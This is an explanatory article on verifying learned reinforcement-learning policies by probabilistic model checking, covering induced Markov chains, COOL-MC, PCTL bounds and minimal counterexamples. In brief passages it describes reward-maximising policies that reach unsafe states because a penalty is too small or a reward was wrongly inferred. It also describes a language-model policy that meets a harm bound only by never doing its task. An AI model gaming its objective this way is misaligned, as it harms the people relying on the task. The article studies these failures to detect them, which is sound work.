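# Using probabilistic counterexamples to debug and repair learned reinforcement-learning policies

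## Policies, Markov models and limits on the probability of harm

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Engineers have used it for game players, robot controllers and, in research, for dosing patients in intensive care. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the software observes. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and engineers cannot tell how often it will do harm by inspecting those numbers.

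Probabilistic model checking is one way to find out how likely a learned policy is to cause harm. An engineer describes the policy's surroundings as a set of situations, gives the probability of moving from each one to the next, and marks some as unsafe. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the policy will reach an unsafe situation. If that probability is above an agreed limit, software can also isolate a counterexample, which is a part of the policy's behaviour that exceeds the limit by itself. Engineers use the counterexample to find the decisions that cause the risk and to repair the policy by replacing single actions, adding a component that blocks dangerous ones (a shield), or training the policy again.

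### What training optimises

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. At each step, the policy receives an observation, which is a list of numbers such as positions, speeds or blood measurements. Each number is called a feature. The policy then chooses an action, and the environment changes, partly by chance, and returns a reward. A policy is memoryless if its choice of action depends only on the current observation.

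The total reward of an episode is its return. Training aims to make the expected return as large as possible:

E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Sometimes this average measures safety directly. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, studied treatment policies on a model that other researchers had derived from about 17,000 patient records. A policy takes 47 clinical features as input and chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, so without discounting, the expected return is the probability of survival. For most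 tasks, designers also reward speed or progress, and include safety as a penalty in the sum.

### Why a high reward does not mean a low risk

If harm is only penalised as one term in a sum of rewards, a policy can cause harm and still achieve a high return. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which an agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from its goal, and each step has a reward of −1. Suppose that moves always work as intended and that entering the unsafe state carries no extra penalty. The policy that maximises return then enters the unsafe state with probability 1, because doing so ends the episode with a return of −1, while reaching the goal gives −2.

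In this example, raising the penalty above two points fixes the problem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove more generally that every reward-maximising policy also minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the reward for entering one is below both R_min and (R_min − R_max)·D/C. Here R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task, D is the longest average time that any policy which eventually finishes can take to end an episode, and C, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. For the agent above, the formula gives (−1 − 0)·2/1 = −2, which matches the two-point threshold.

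So reward alone can, in principle, produce safe behaviour. But computing D and C exactly requires knowing how every policy behaves from every state, so in practice the penalty is estimated during learning, and penalties much larger than necessary slow learning down. The theorem also applies only to exactly optimal policies, which training a neural network rarely guarantees. Finally, the lowest achievable probability of harm may still be high. If it is 0.3, the right penalty yields a policy with a 0.3 probability of harm, and somebody still has to compute that probability and decide whether it is acceptable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that safety is "not merely another reward term", since a violation may be rare and catastrophic, and there may be no smooth penalty that represents it.

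A policy that is optimal for one objective can be suboptimal for another. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the highest chance of winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, while a policy optimised for picking the cherries does so with probability 0.912. The model checker computed both policies directly, so neither figure reflects training error.

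The problem is worse when the reward itself is wrong. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) had an agent infer its reward from an expert's demonstrations on a grid of 64 cells, where one move in five goes in a random direction. All 10,000 demonstrations reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The inferred reward set the goal apart but did not distinguish the unsafe cells from their neighbours, and the optimal policy for this reward entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 82.6%. The probability for the expert's own policy was 24.6%, so the demonstrations must have been selected from its successes, which left the agent no failures to learn from.

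Running a policy many times and counting failures works when failures are common, but it can miss rare ones. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) studied policies for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Every step earns a point until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the reward fully captures safety. They took six high-scoring policies, each averaging at least 490 of 500 points over 30 episodes, and tried to prove that no starting position leads to a failure within 200 steps. The proof failed for all six, in one case after only 27 steps. The method is conservative, so a failed proof does not show that a policy is unsafe, but for two of the six they found real episodes that ended in failure. One of those two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure.

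König and colleagues want no failures at all, but a risk of 12 in 100 million is tiny and well below a limit of a few per cent. Their experiment is good evidence that average return hides rare failures. The grid and the two-step example are better evidence that policies with high returns can fail often.

### A model with choices and chances

Computing the probability of harm requires a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state; a finite set of actions; and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. Labels such as "goal" or "unsafe" mark the states of interest. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe each move in two stages, in which something selects an action and then chance determines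 the next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

For example, a delivery robot starts at s0 and can take a short or a long route to a corridor, s1. On the short route, it sometimes strays onto a wet ledge, s2, from which it may fall.

| State | Action | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | short | s1 with 0.8, s2 with 0.2 |
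| s0 (start) | long | s1 with 1 |
| s1 (corridor) | careful | goal with 0.95, s2 with 0.05 |
| s1 (corridor) | hurry | goal with 0.8, s2 with 0.2 |
| s2 (wet ledge) | fast | fall with 0.5, goal with 0.5 |
| s2 (wet ledge) | slow | fall with 0.45, goal with 0.55 |

The episode ends at the goal or with a fall, and the fallen state carries the label "unsafe". We assume that the robot observes its current state. It chooses between two actions in each of three states, so there are eight memoryless policies that always pick the same action in the same state. The trained policy is one of them and picks short at s0, careful at s1 and fast at s2.

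A policy that fixes the action in every state removes the choices from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a model with a single distribution over next states for each state. This chain is called the policy's induced chain. For the robot, it consists of three rows of the table: short, careful and fast. The same construction works for a neural policy over thousands of states, but it requires a tool that queries the network state by state.

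### Computing the unsafe probability

The unsafe probability of a state is the probability that a run from there ever reaches a state labelled unsafe. Write x0, x1 and x2 for the values at s0, s1 and s2. A fallen robot has the value 1, and a robot at the goal has the value 0 because it can no longer fall. Everywhere else the value is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by the chance of moving to each. Under the trained policy this gives three equations:

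x2 = 0.5·1 + 0.5·0 = 0.5

x1 = 0.95·0 + 0.05·x2 = 0.025

x0 = 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2 = 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12

From the start, then, the robot falls in 12% of deliveries.

Working backwards is enough here because the robot never returns to a state it has left, but many systems do. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that attempts a task repeatedly. With its safer procedure, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and restarts with probability 0.6. Infinitely many different runs end in failure, because the system can restart any number of times first. The total probability of these runs, x, satisfies x = 0.6·x + 0.1, so x = 0.25.

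In general, the equations have the form x = A·x + b. The list x holds the unknown probabilities, one for each state that is not unsafe but can lead to an unsafe state. The matrix A holds the probabilities of moving among those states, and b holds the probability of moving from each of them directly into an unsafe state. For the robot, b is (0, 0, 0.5), because it can fall only from the ledge. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states the standard theorem that this system has exactly one solution, the reachability probabilities. Uniqueness depends on first setting the values of states that cannot reach an unsafe one to 0. Otherwise, a goal state that only leads back to itself would add the equation x = x, which every number satisfies.

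For large models, programs often approximate the solution rather than compute it exactly. One common method, value iteration, starts the unknown values at zero and applies the equations repeatedly until the values barely change. Forejt and colleagues apply it to the probability that the repeating task succeeds, which is exactly 0.75. Stopping once a round changes no value by more than 0.001 gives 0.74849 for the initial state, an error larger than the threshold. Because the values approach the solution from below, stopping early underestimates the probability of harm and makes a policy look safer than it is. This error matters only when the result is close to the limit, where it could turn a failure into a pass.

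### Writing the limit down

Model checkers need the requirement in a formal language. A common one is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), and the robot's requirement in it reads:

P≤0.08 (eventually unsafe)

The part in brackets holds for any run that reaches a state labelled "unsafe" at some point. Many papers and tools abbreviate "eventually" to F or ◇. The part in front requires the combined probability of all such runs, from the initial state, to be at most 0.08, the safety bound. Replacing "≤0.08" with "=?" makes the model checker compute the probability itself. The formula can also include a time limit, as in Zhou and Li's example, which counted only runs that reached an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

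A PCTL requirement of this kind applies to the whole chain, so no single run can violate it. The bound permits falls in up to 8% of deliveries, and one fall doesn't show that the policy exceeds that limit. A counterexample is therefore more complicated here than in ordinary software testing, where one bad run is enough to demonstrate a bug.

People choose the bound, and the model checker does not test whether 0.08 is reasonable. Zhou and Li note that someone may set or tighten the bound after training. Their expert's policy has a 24.6% probability of harm, so it fails a bound of 20%, which may not have been considered when the expert acted.

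The robot's unsafe probability is 0.12, so the trained policy violates its bound of 0.08. Over 1,000 deliveries the robot would fall about 120 times, while the bound allows 80. Ordinary testing would have exposed a failure rate that large, and neither the number of falls nor the unsafe probability helps an engineer much in repairing the policy. The robot can reach the ledge directly from the start or later from the corridor, and the figure 0.12 does not separate the risk of these two paths. It also does not identify which decision to change. The ledge has the highest unsafe probability of the three states, but the choice made there is not necessarily the one to alter. The probabilities in the table are also estimates. If the short route really leads onto the ledge with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2, a repair that works in the model may not keep the real robot under 0.08.

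## Building the Markov chain of a trained policy

The delivery robot's induced chain was three rows of a table, but for a neural policy, a program has to find the rows by running the network. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that does this by connecting trained policies to the probabilistic model checker Storm.

### From the initial state to a finished chain

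COOL-MC needs an MDP, a trained policy and a PCTL requirement. The engineer writes the MDP in PRISM, a modelling language in which each line describes one action. The robot's short route would look like this:

`[short] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=2);`

The condition before the arrow, called a guard, makes the action available only when s is 0. The part after the arrow gives the possible next values of s and their probabilities. The tool can use such lines to work out what follows any single state without building the whole MDP.

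Gross sets out the procedure in the sepsis study as a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before returning to the others:

1. Start at the initial state.
2. If the chain already contains the current state, or if the state is irrelevant to the requirement, skip it.
3. Otherwise, add the state to the chain and attach its labels, such as "unsafe".
4. Convert the state into the observation that the policy takes as input, run the network, and read off the selected action.
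5. For every next state that this action can produce, copy the probability from the MDP and repeat from step 2.
6. When no states remain, pass the chain to Storm.

For the robot, the network selects short at s0, which leads to s1 or s2. At s1 it selects careful, which leads to the goal or s2, and at s2 it selects fast. The search never expands the actions long, hurry or slow. The finished chain has all five states of the MDP but only six of its eleven transitions, not counting those that keep the robot in an end state.

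Step 2 can save a lot of work. In another paper, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges over 20 years. To find the probability that a bridge fails, the tool built 27,856 states, and the run took 51 seconds. To find the probability that a bridge falls into poor condition, it built 5,174 states, and the run took 6.5 seconds. The second search can stop earlier because a bridge becomes poor before it fails.

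Step 4 has two complications. First, the model's states may have a different form from the policy's input. In the sepsis model, the states are plain numbers, and the tool translates each one into the policy's clinical features before it runs the network. Second, the network may select an action that the guards forbid. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026). In the bridge model, that action is to do nothing to any bridge, so if the network selects repairs that exceed the budget, the chain contains no repairs for that year. The computed probability is for the network combined with this rule, and it applies to a real controller only if the controller uses the same rule.

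### Why the number of layers does not matter

The search uses only the network's output. If the policy always picks the same action in a given state, the search needs to run the network only once per reachable state. Extra layers slow each run but don't change the number of runs or the size of the chain. COOL-MC handles the bridge policy, which has four hidden layers of 512 neurons, the same way it would handle a lookup table.

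Most neural-network verifiers take a whole region of inputs, such as every sensor reading within some distance of a given one, and try to prove that no input in it produces an unsafe action. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier has to analyze the network's internal calculations. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that this problem is NP-hard and that, in the worst case, the running time of exact methods grows exponentially with network size. COOL-MC avoids this difficulty because a finite MDP gives it a finite list of inputs. Its result therefore does not cover observations outside that list, such as a slightly wrong sensor reading, unless the engineer models them.

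The result is exact in that it has no sampling error. The chain includes every state the policy can reach before the outcome is settled, and every transition out of those states. Any omitted state is either reached with probability zero or cannot change the result. Storm still solves the equations numerically, and Gross allowed for an error of 0.0001 when setting limits. The result is also exact only for the MDP as specified, so errors in the MDP's probabilities can make it wrong for the real system.

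The result also holds only for the requirement the engineer checked. In the weight-space study, six small networks drove a simulated taxi, and each completed two jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks on a model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two completed it with probability 0. The failures were in states after the second job, which the earlier check did not reach.

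### How large the chains are

The first nine rows below come from tests that Gross and colleagues ran in 2022 on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The last three come from the 2026 sepsis and bridge studies and from *COOL-MC* (2026), in which a policy orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank.

| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Time to build + check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
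| Frozen lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 s + 0 s |
| Smart grid | 271 | 10,144 | 40 | 176 | 0.48 s + 0 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.8 s + 0 s |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 s + 0 s |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 s + 0 s |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 s + 0.28 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s + 226 s |
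| Collision avoidance, 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s + 314 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s, then failed |
| Sepsis | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 | – |
| Bridges | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51 s in total |
| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,209 | 41,987 | – |

The savings vary because policies differ in how much of their environment they control. In collision avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. Three objects on 100 cells have 100³ = 1,000,000 possible arrangements, and the chain for the 10×10 grid has exactly that many states. The obstacles move whatever the agent does, so the policy rules out no arrangement. It only reduces the number of transitions to about a quarter, because the chain keeps one action per state. (The query here was the expected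 number of steps before a collision, not a probability.)

The sepsis chain also keeps all of its MDP's states, but it has 69% fewer transitions. By contrast, the blood bank's policy decides how much stock arrives, and its chain has only 0.3% of the MDP's states. The bridge policy picks one of up to 63 combinations of repairs each year, which removes 99.6% of the transitions.

If Storm can handle the full MDP, it can compute the safest possible policy directly, which raises the question of why anyone would verify a learned one. In the platelet study, the probability of running out of stock within 200 steps is about 3 in 10 billion under the safest policy and 2.9% under the learned one. Storm also solved the full bridge and sepsis models. Of the studies in the table, collision avoidance on the 10×10 grid is the clearest case for building only the chain, because Storm ran out of memory on the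 full MDP but could check the chain.

Gross gives another reason to train a network even when the full model fits in memory. A policy computed by Storm assigns actions to numbered states, so it provides no action for a patient who is not in the model. A network that takes clinical features as input can output an action for such a patient, but the check on the Markov chain does not cover that action.

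Building the chain saves memory but often takes longer than building the full MDP. The tool has to leave Storm and run the network at every state, which accounts for most of the running time in the table. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) timed both approaches on a version of Crazy Climber, a game in which a climber dodges falling objects. Building and checking the full MDP took 0.4 seconds, while the chain of a policy with one action per state took 146 seconds. The work around each query can affect running time as much as the number of states does. When Gross repeated a bridge query with one input feature fixed, the runs took between 1,788 and 2,540 seconds, although none of the chains had more than 27,210 states.

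### Policies that choose at random or leave choices open

Many training methods produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. The 2022 version of COOL-MC kept only the most probable action. Gross and Spieker instead expand every action with a probability above zero and weight its outcomes:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the MDP's probability of moving from s to s′ under a. The result is again a Markov chain. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses the same construction for policies that run on quantum circuits.

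Suppose the delivery robot picks careful in the corridor with probability 0.9 and hurry with probability 0.1. It then moves from the corridor to the ledge with probability 0.9·0.05 + 0.1·0.2 = 0.065. The unsafe probability is therefore 0.065·0.5 = 0.0325 from the corridor and 0.8·0.0325 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.126 from the start. A check that kept only the most probable action would give 0.12 from the start.

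The gap can be much larger. In Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker found a collision probability of 0 when they kept only the most probable action and 1 when they included every action the policy might take. The query has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step can add up to near certainty. In two other tasks, both methods gave the same probability: 0.7 for safely crossing a road and 0.84 for colliding within 100 steps. An engineer should therefore verify the policy in the form in which it will run, which means keeping only the most probable action if the deployed software always takes it.

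Including every action takes a lot of computation. The Crazy Climber chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states and took 1,313 seconds instead of 146. In every task that Gross and Spieker tested, the stochastic policy's chain had as many states as the full MDP. It had fewer transitions only because it merges actions that lead to the same next state.

A permissive policy allows a set of actions in each state without assigning them probabilities. The result is a smaller MDP instead of a chain, because choices remain. Storm computes the lowest and highest unsafe probability over all ways of making these choices. If the robot may pick either careful or hurry in the corridor, its unsafe probability lies between 0.12 and 0.18. The stochastic robot's 0.126 must fall inside this range, because picking between the two actions at random is one way of making the choice.

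Gross and colleagues used permissive policies to study a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge. If the gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the permissive policy allows every action that the network would select at any of the three. If the highest failure probability is within the safety bound, the taxi is safe in the model whichever of these actions it takes, but if only the lowest is within the bound, the check is inconclusive. The tool can also replace a group of values with a single representative. For example, the network can receive level 6 whenever the tank holds between 6 and 10 units. Each state then has only one action, which gives an ordinary Markov chain, but the result applies only to that replacement.

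### Sampling and abstraction

Deep statistical model checking simulates the MDP many times instead of building the Markov chain. It runs the network to choose each action and counts how often the requirement fails. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes a test of the method on a driving task in which a car must reach its goal without hitting a wall. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) says that MoGym, a toolbox for training and checking policies, includes the method. Like COOL-MC, the method can use any network as a black box. It also needs an executable formal model, which must be written in a language called JANI for current versions.

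Sampling produces an estimate with a margin of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 independent runs put the estimate within 0.01 of the true probability with at least 95% confidence, however many states the model has. That makes sampling attractive for a model like the 12×12 grid, and a margin of 0.01 is usually enough to test a bound of 0.08. Rare failures remain a problem, as they were in the CartPole tests. COOL-MC took 57 seconds to compute that Gross's bridge policy exhausts its budget with a probability of about 1.2 in a million. A simulation would need over 800,000 runs for this to happen once on average.

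No program can visit continuous states, such as exact positions and speeds, one by one, so Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state space into regions. For each region, they compute lower and upper limits on the probability that the network picks each action anywhere within it, and they work out which regions can come next. The result is an interval MDP, a model in which each transition has a range of probabilities. They prove that, for any starting point in a region, the model's worst-case probability of failure within a fixed number of steps is never lower than the true probability.

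The method's upper bound on risk is never below the true risk, but it can be well above it. If the network picks a fatal action with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 in some region, and otherwise stays in the region, the worst-case risk over two steps is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If the true probability is 0.1 throughout the region, the actual risk is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The policy would then meet a risk limit of 0.2, but the method could not prove this until it had split the region into smaller ones and narrowed the range. Bacci and Parker automate this splitting because their first, coarse regions gave bounds too high to be useful.

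Bacci and Parker's method also has to translate the network into a mathematical optimisation problem, which restricts the kinds of network it can handle. Gross and Spieker argue that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. The environment in Bacci and Parker's basic model is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the policy, although they say other discrete sources of randomness would be easy to add.

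Predicate abstraction also groups states by whether conditions such as "fuel is below 4" are true, then works out which groups the policy can reach. If the policy can't reach an unsafe group, it is safe in every state the groups cover. This suits a requirement that harm must never happen, but not a bound of 8% on its probability, because the groups show only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are.

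### Language models as policies

Because COOL-MC needs only an action for each state, the policy does not have to come from reinforcement learning. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) replace the network with a language model. One function turns the state into a prompt that describes the task and the current situation. Another extracts an action from the model's reply, or uses a default if it finds none. Fixed random seeds make the model give the same reply to the same prompt, so the model and the two functions together behave as a memoryless policy.

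The experiments tested five small open language models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the frozen lake task, an agent crosses a slippery 4×4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the language models fell in with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the taxi task, three of the five ran out of fuel with probability 1, while the trained policy never did. In a simplified stock market, one went bankrupt with probability 0.15, three never did, and the run for the fifth had not finished after five hours.

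The fifth model on the frozen lake, Mistral 7B, had an unsafe probability of 0, lower than the trained policy's. But its chain had only four states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven cells, so the agent never reached the goal. It never fell in because it stayed near the start. A policy that does nothing useful can satisfy a requirement that limits only harm, so engineers usually need a second requirement that the policy completes the task.

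Speed was a problem too. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 took 15,276 seconds to produce a Markov chain of 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state, because it generates lengthy reasoning before each answer. The size of the network may not matter in principle, but here the time needed to run it limited what was feasible.

These results are weak evidence about current language models. In November 2026, Gross gave two much stronger ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the PRISM model and the requirement, and had each write the weights of a small neural network without any training. COOL-MC then checked each network. Across three tasks, all 18 networks achieved the best possible probability, including 0.822 for reaching the goal on the frozen lake, before the language models were given any optimal actions or model-checking results. Getting a usable network sometimes took several tries,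 and the most common error was a weight matrix with the wrong number of rows. Gross cautions that the language models' training data may have included these public benchmarks. This approach also avoids the speed problem, because the language model only writes the network, and COOL-MC runs that small network at each state.

The same study shows that checking a policy state by state cannot replace building the chain. One of the taxi networks picked an optimal action in only 39% of the model's states, yet it completed its two jobs with probability 1, because its mistakes did not affect the outcome from the initial state. Another run had the stricter requirement that the taxi never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel before both jobs are done. A network that picked optimal actions in 98.4% of the states met this requirement with probability 0, because its few errors were in states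 that affected the outcome.

Language-model agents in practical use are harder to check because they usually act on a growing history of messages and tool results, and nobody has written an MDP of their environment. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study in its collection that applied this kind of PCTL model checking to such agents' plans. It does mention AgentGuard, a system outside that collection, which learns an MDP from an agent's behaviour and checks it while the agent runs.

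### Memory, continuous actions and state explosion

COOL-MC requires a memoryless policy. A policy with memory could choose differently on two visits to the same state, and the chain cannot represent this. The usual remedy is to add the relevant history to the state, which multiplies the number of states. On the 10×10 collision grid, an agent that moves one cell at a time could have come from up to five cells, counting the one it is in. Adding the agent's previous cell to the state could therefore turn one million states into as many as five million, well above the three million at which the 12×12 check failed.

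Actions must also be discrete. The sepsis model divides each of two drug doses into five levels, which gives 25 actions. A policy that outputs an exact dose would need similar rounding before the tool could check it, and the check would then apply to the rounded doses.

The most serious limit is the number of reachable states, which grows much faster than the system being modelled. Three objects on an n×n grid have n⁶ possible arrangements, so lengthening each side by 20%, from 10 cells to 12, nearly triples the size of the chain. Adding a third obstacle to the 10×10 grid would multiply it by 100. Fixing the policy's actions does not slow this growth when chance can produce every arrangement regardless of the policy, as it can here.

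## What counts as a counterexample to a safety bound

When a model checker finds that an induced chain exceeds its safety bound, it returns a single number, such as 0.12 for the delivery robot. A counterexample narrows the violation down to part of the chain, so an engineer can study that part instead of every state the policy can reach.

### Why one failing run is not enough

One fall does not refute the robot's bound of 0.08. A robot that falls in exactly 8% of its deliveries meets the bound, but it has a 57% chance of falling at least once in ten deliveries.

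Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore define a counterexample as a set of paths. Each path is a sequence of states that begins at the initial state and stops on first reaching an unsafe one. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. The set is a counterexample if these probabilities add up to more than the bound. The trained robot has only two such paths:

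| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| s0 → s2 → fall | 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.10 |
| s0 → s1 → s2 → fall | 0.8 · 0.05 · 0.5 = 0.02 |

The first path's probability alone exceeds the bound of 0.08, so the path is a counterexample. A single failing run, in which the robot falls on this route, would show only that the path exists, whereas the model also gives its probability. If the bound were 0.11, neither path alone would exceed it, and the counterexample would have to contain both.

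Han and colleagues call a counterexample minimal if no other has fewer paths, and smallest if it also has the highest probability among the minimal ones. To find a smallest counterexample, they replace each transition probability p with a length, −log p. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding lengths, so the most probable path is the shortest. A route-finding algorithm can list the paths from shortest to longest and stop when their total probability passes the bound. With natural logarithms, the robot's two paths have lengths of about 2.3 and 3.9. If the requirement has a time limit, the algorithm considers only paths with at most that many steps.

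### Loops and critical subsystems

Path sets become unwieldy when a policy can return to the same state. Suppose a policy retries a task from one state, and each attempt leads back to that state with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and succeeds with probability 0.01. The unsafe probability x satisfies x = 0.98·x + 0.01, so x = 0.5.

A path that repeats n times before failing has a probability of 0.98ⁿ·0.01, so the k most probable paths have a total probability of 0.5·(1 − 0.98ᵏ). A counterexample needs 80 paths to exceed a bound of 0.4 and 194 to exceed 0.49. If the requirement were a probability strictly less than 0.5, the policy would violate it, but no finite set of paths could prove this. For "at most" bounds, Han and colleagues prove that a finite set always exists. An engineer also learns little more from the 80 paths than from the first one, since they differ only in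 the number of repeats.

A critical subsystem avoids listing paths individually. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a subset of the chain's states and transitions in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state still exceeds the bound. The subset must include the initial state, and every transition in it keeps its original probability. For the retrying policy, the repeating state and the failure state are enough. Together they contain every failing path, however long, so the probability of reaching failure within the subsystem is the full 0.5.

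For the robot, the subsystem {s0, s2, fall} is critical. The robot moves from s0 to s2 with probability 0.2 and falls from s2 with probability 0.5, so the subsystem's unsafe probability is 0.10. The subsystem leaves out the corridor, s1. No smaller subsystem is critical, because the robot cannot fall directly from s0.

When the transition from s0 to s1 is deleted, its 0.8 probability must not go to the remaining transition. Otherwise the robot would always reach the ledge, and the subsystem would have an unsafe probability of 0.5 instead of the true 0.12. In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) send the probability of every deleted transition to a dead end that does not count as unsafe. They prove that the resulting subsystem never has a higher unsafe probability than the full model, so if the subsystem exceeds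 the bound, the full model does too.

The smallest path set and the smallest subsystem can cover different parts of a chain. Ábrahám and colleagues give the example of a nine-state chain with an unsafe probability of 11/12 and a bound of 0.4. The smallest path set has three paths, which pass through six states and have a total probability of 0.4375. A critical subsystem needs only four states. Two of them form a loop, and the paths around it help raise the subsystem's unsafe probability to 5/12, or about 0.417.

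A counterexample may cover only part of the risk. In the nine-state chain, the unsafe paths outside the four-state subsystem have a total probability of 11/12 − 5/12 = 1/2, which is also above the bound of 0.4. If an engineer made every path in the counterexample harmless and changed nothing else, the chain would still violate its bound.

### Finding a minimal subsystem

A subsystem is minimal if no other critical subsystem has fewer states. Ábrahám and colleagues describe how to find one with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state has a variable x, which is 1 if the subsystem keeps the state and 0 otherwise, and a variable p for the unsafe probability from that state within the subsystem. With F for the fallen state, the robot's program is:

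minimise x0 + x1 + x2 + xF − ½·p0

subject to:

- p0 > 0.08
- pF = xF
- p0 ≤ x0, p1 ≤ x1 and p2 ≤ x2
- p0 ≤ 0.8·p1 + 0.2·p2
- p1 ≤ 0.05·p2
- p2 ≤ 0.5·pF

The goal does not appear because it cannot lead to a fall. The last three constraints are the earlier equations for the unsafe probability, loosened into inequalities. The constraints p ≤ x set the probability to 0 in any state that the subsystem drops. The term −½·p0 breaks ties in favour of the more probable subsystem. It never counts for more than half a state, so it never makes the subsystem larger.

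The solution keeps s0, s2 and F, with p0 = 0.10, and has an objective value of 2.95. Keeping s1 as well would raise it to 3.94.

The solution is also a proof that anyone can check by hand. Funke and colleagues show that any numbers that satisfy such inequalities never exceed the true unsafe probabilities. Substituting p0 = 0.10, p1 = 0, p2 = 0.5 and pF = 1 into the inequalities therefore proves that the robot violates its bound, even if the solver is faulty. States with the value 0 contribute nothing to this proof, so finding a minimal subsystem means finding a proof with as many zeros as possible.

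That search is hard. Funke and colleagues prove that deciding whether a critical subsystem of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for chains without loops. When they tested the exact method on models of two communication protocols, one with 15,875 states, the method reached a 30-minute time limit in almost every case.

Heuristics are faster but may return a larger subsystem than necessary. *The COMICS Tool* (2012) describes one that adds the most probable paths until their states and transitions form a critical subsystem. For the retrying policy, one path is enough because the resulting subsystem also includes the transition that repeats. Funke and colleagues instead solve a short series of ordinary linear programs, each of which pushes small values towards zero. *SWITSS* (2020) presents a tool for computing small subsystems that includes this heuristic. A subsystem that is larger than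 necessary is still a valid counterexample, and a model checker can confirm its probability.

A chain may have several counterexamples. To find another, an engineer can add a blocking clause, a constraint that excludes part of an earlier solution, and run the program again. For the robot, blocking the transition from s0 to s2 leaves only the path through the corridor. That path has a probability of 0.02, which is below the 0.08 bound, so the program has no solution. Every counterexample to the bound must therefore contain the blocked transition.

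### Counterexamples in the chain and in the whole MDP

A trained policy fixes the action in every state of the chain it induces, but the whole MDP leaves the actions open. Ábrahám and colleagues therefore define a counterexample for an MDP as a policy together with a counterexample in the chain that policy induces. This refutes the claim that every possible policy meets the bound, though the policy in the counterexample may be one that nobody trained.

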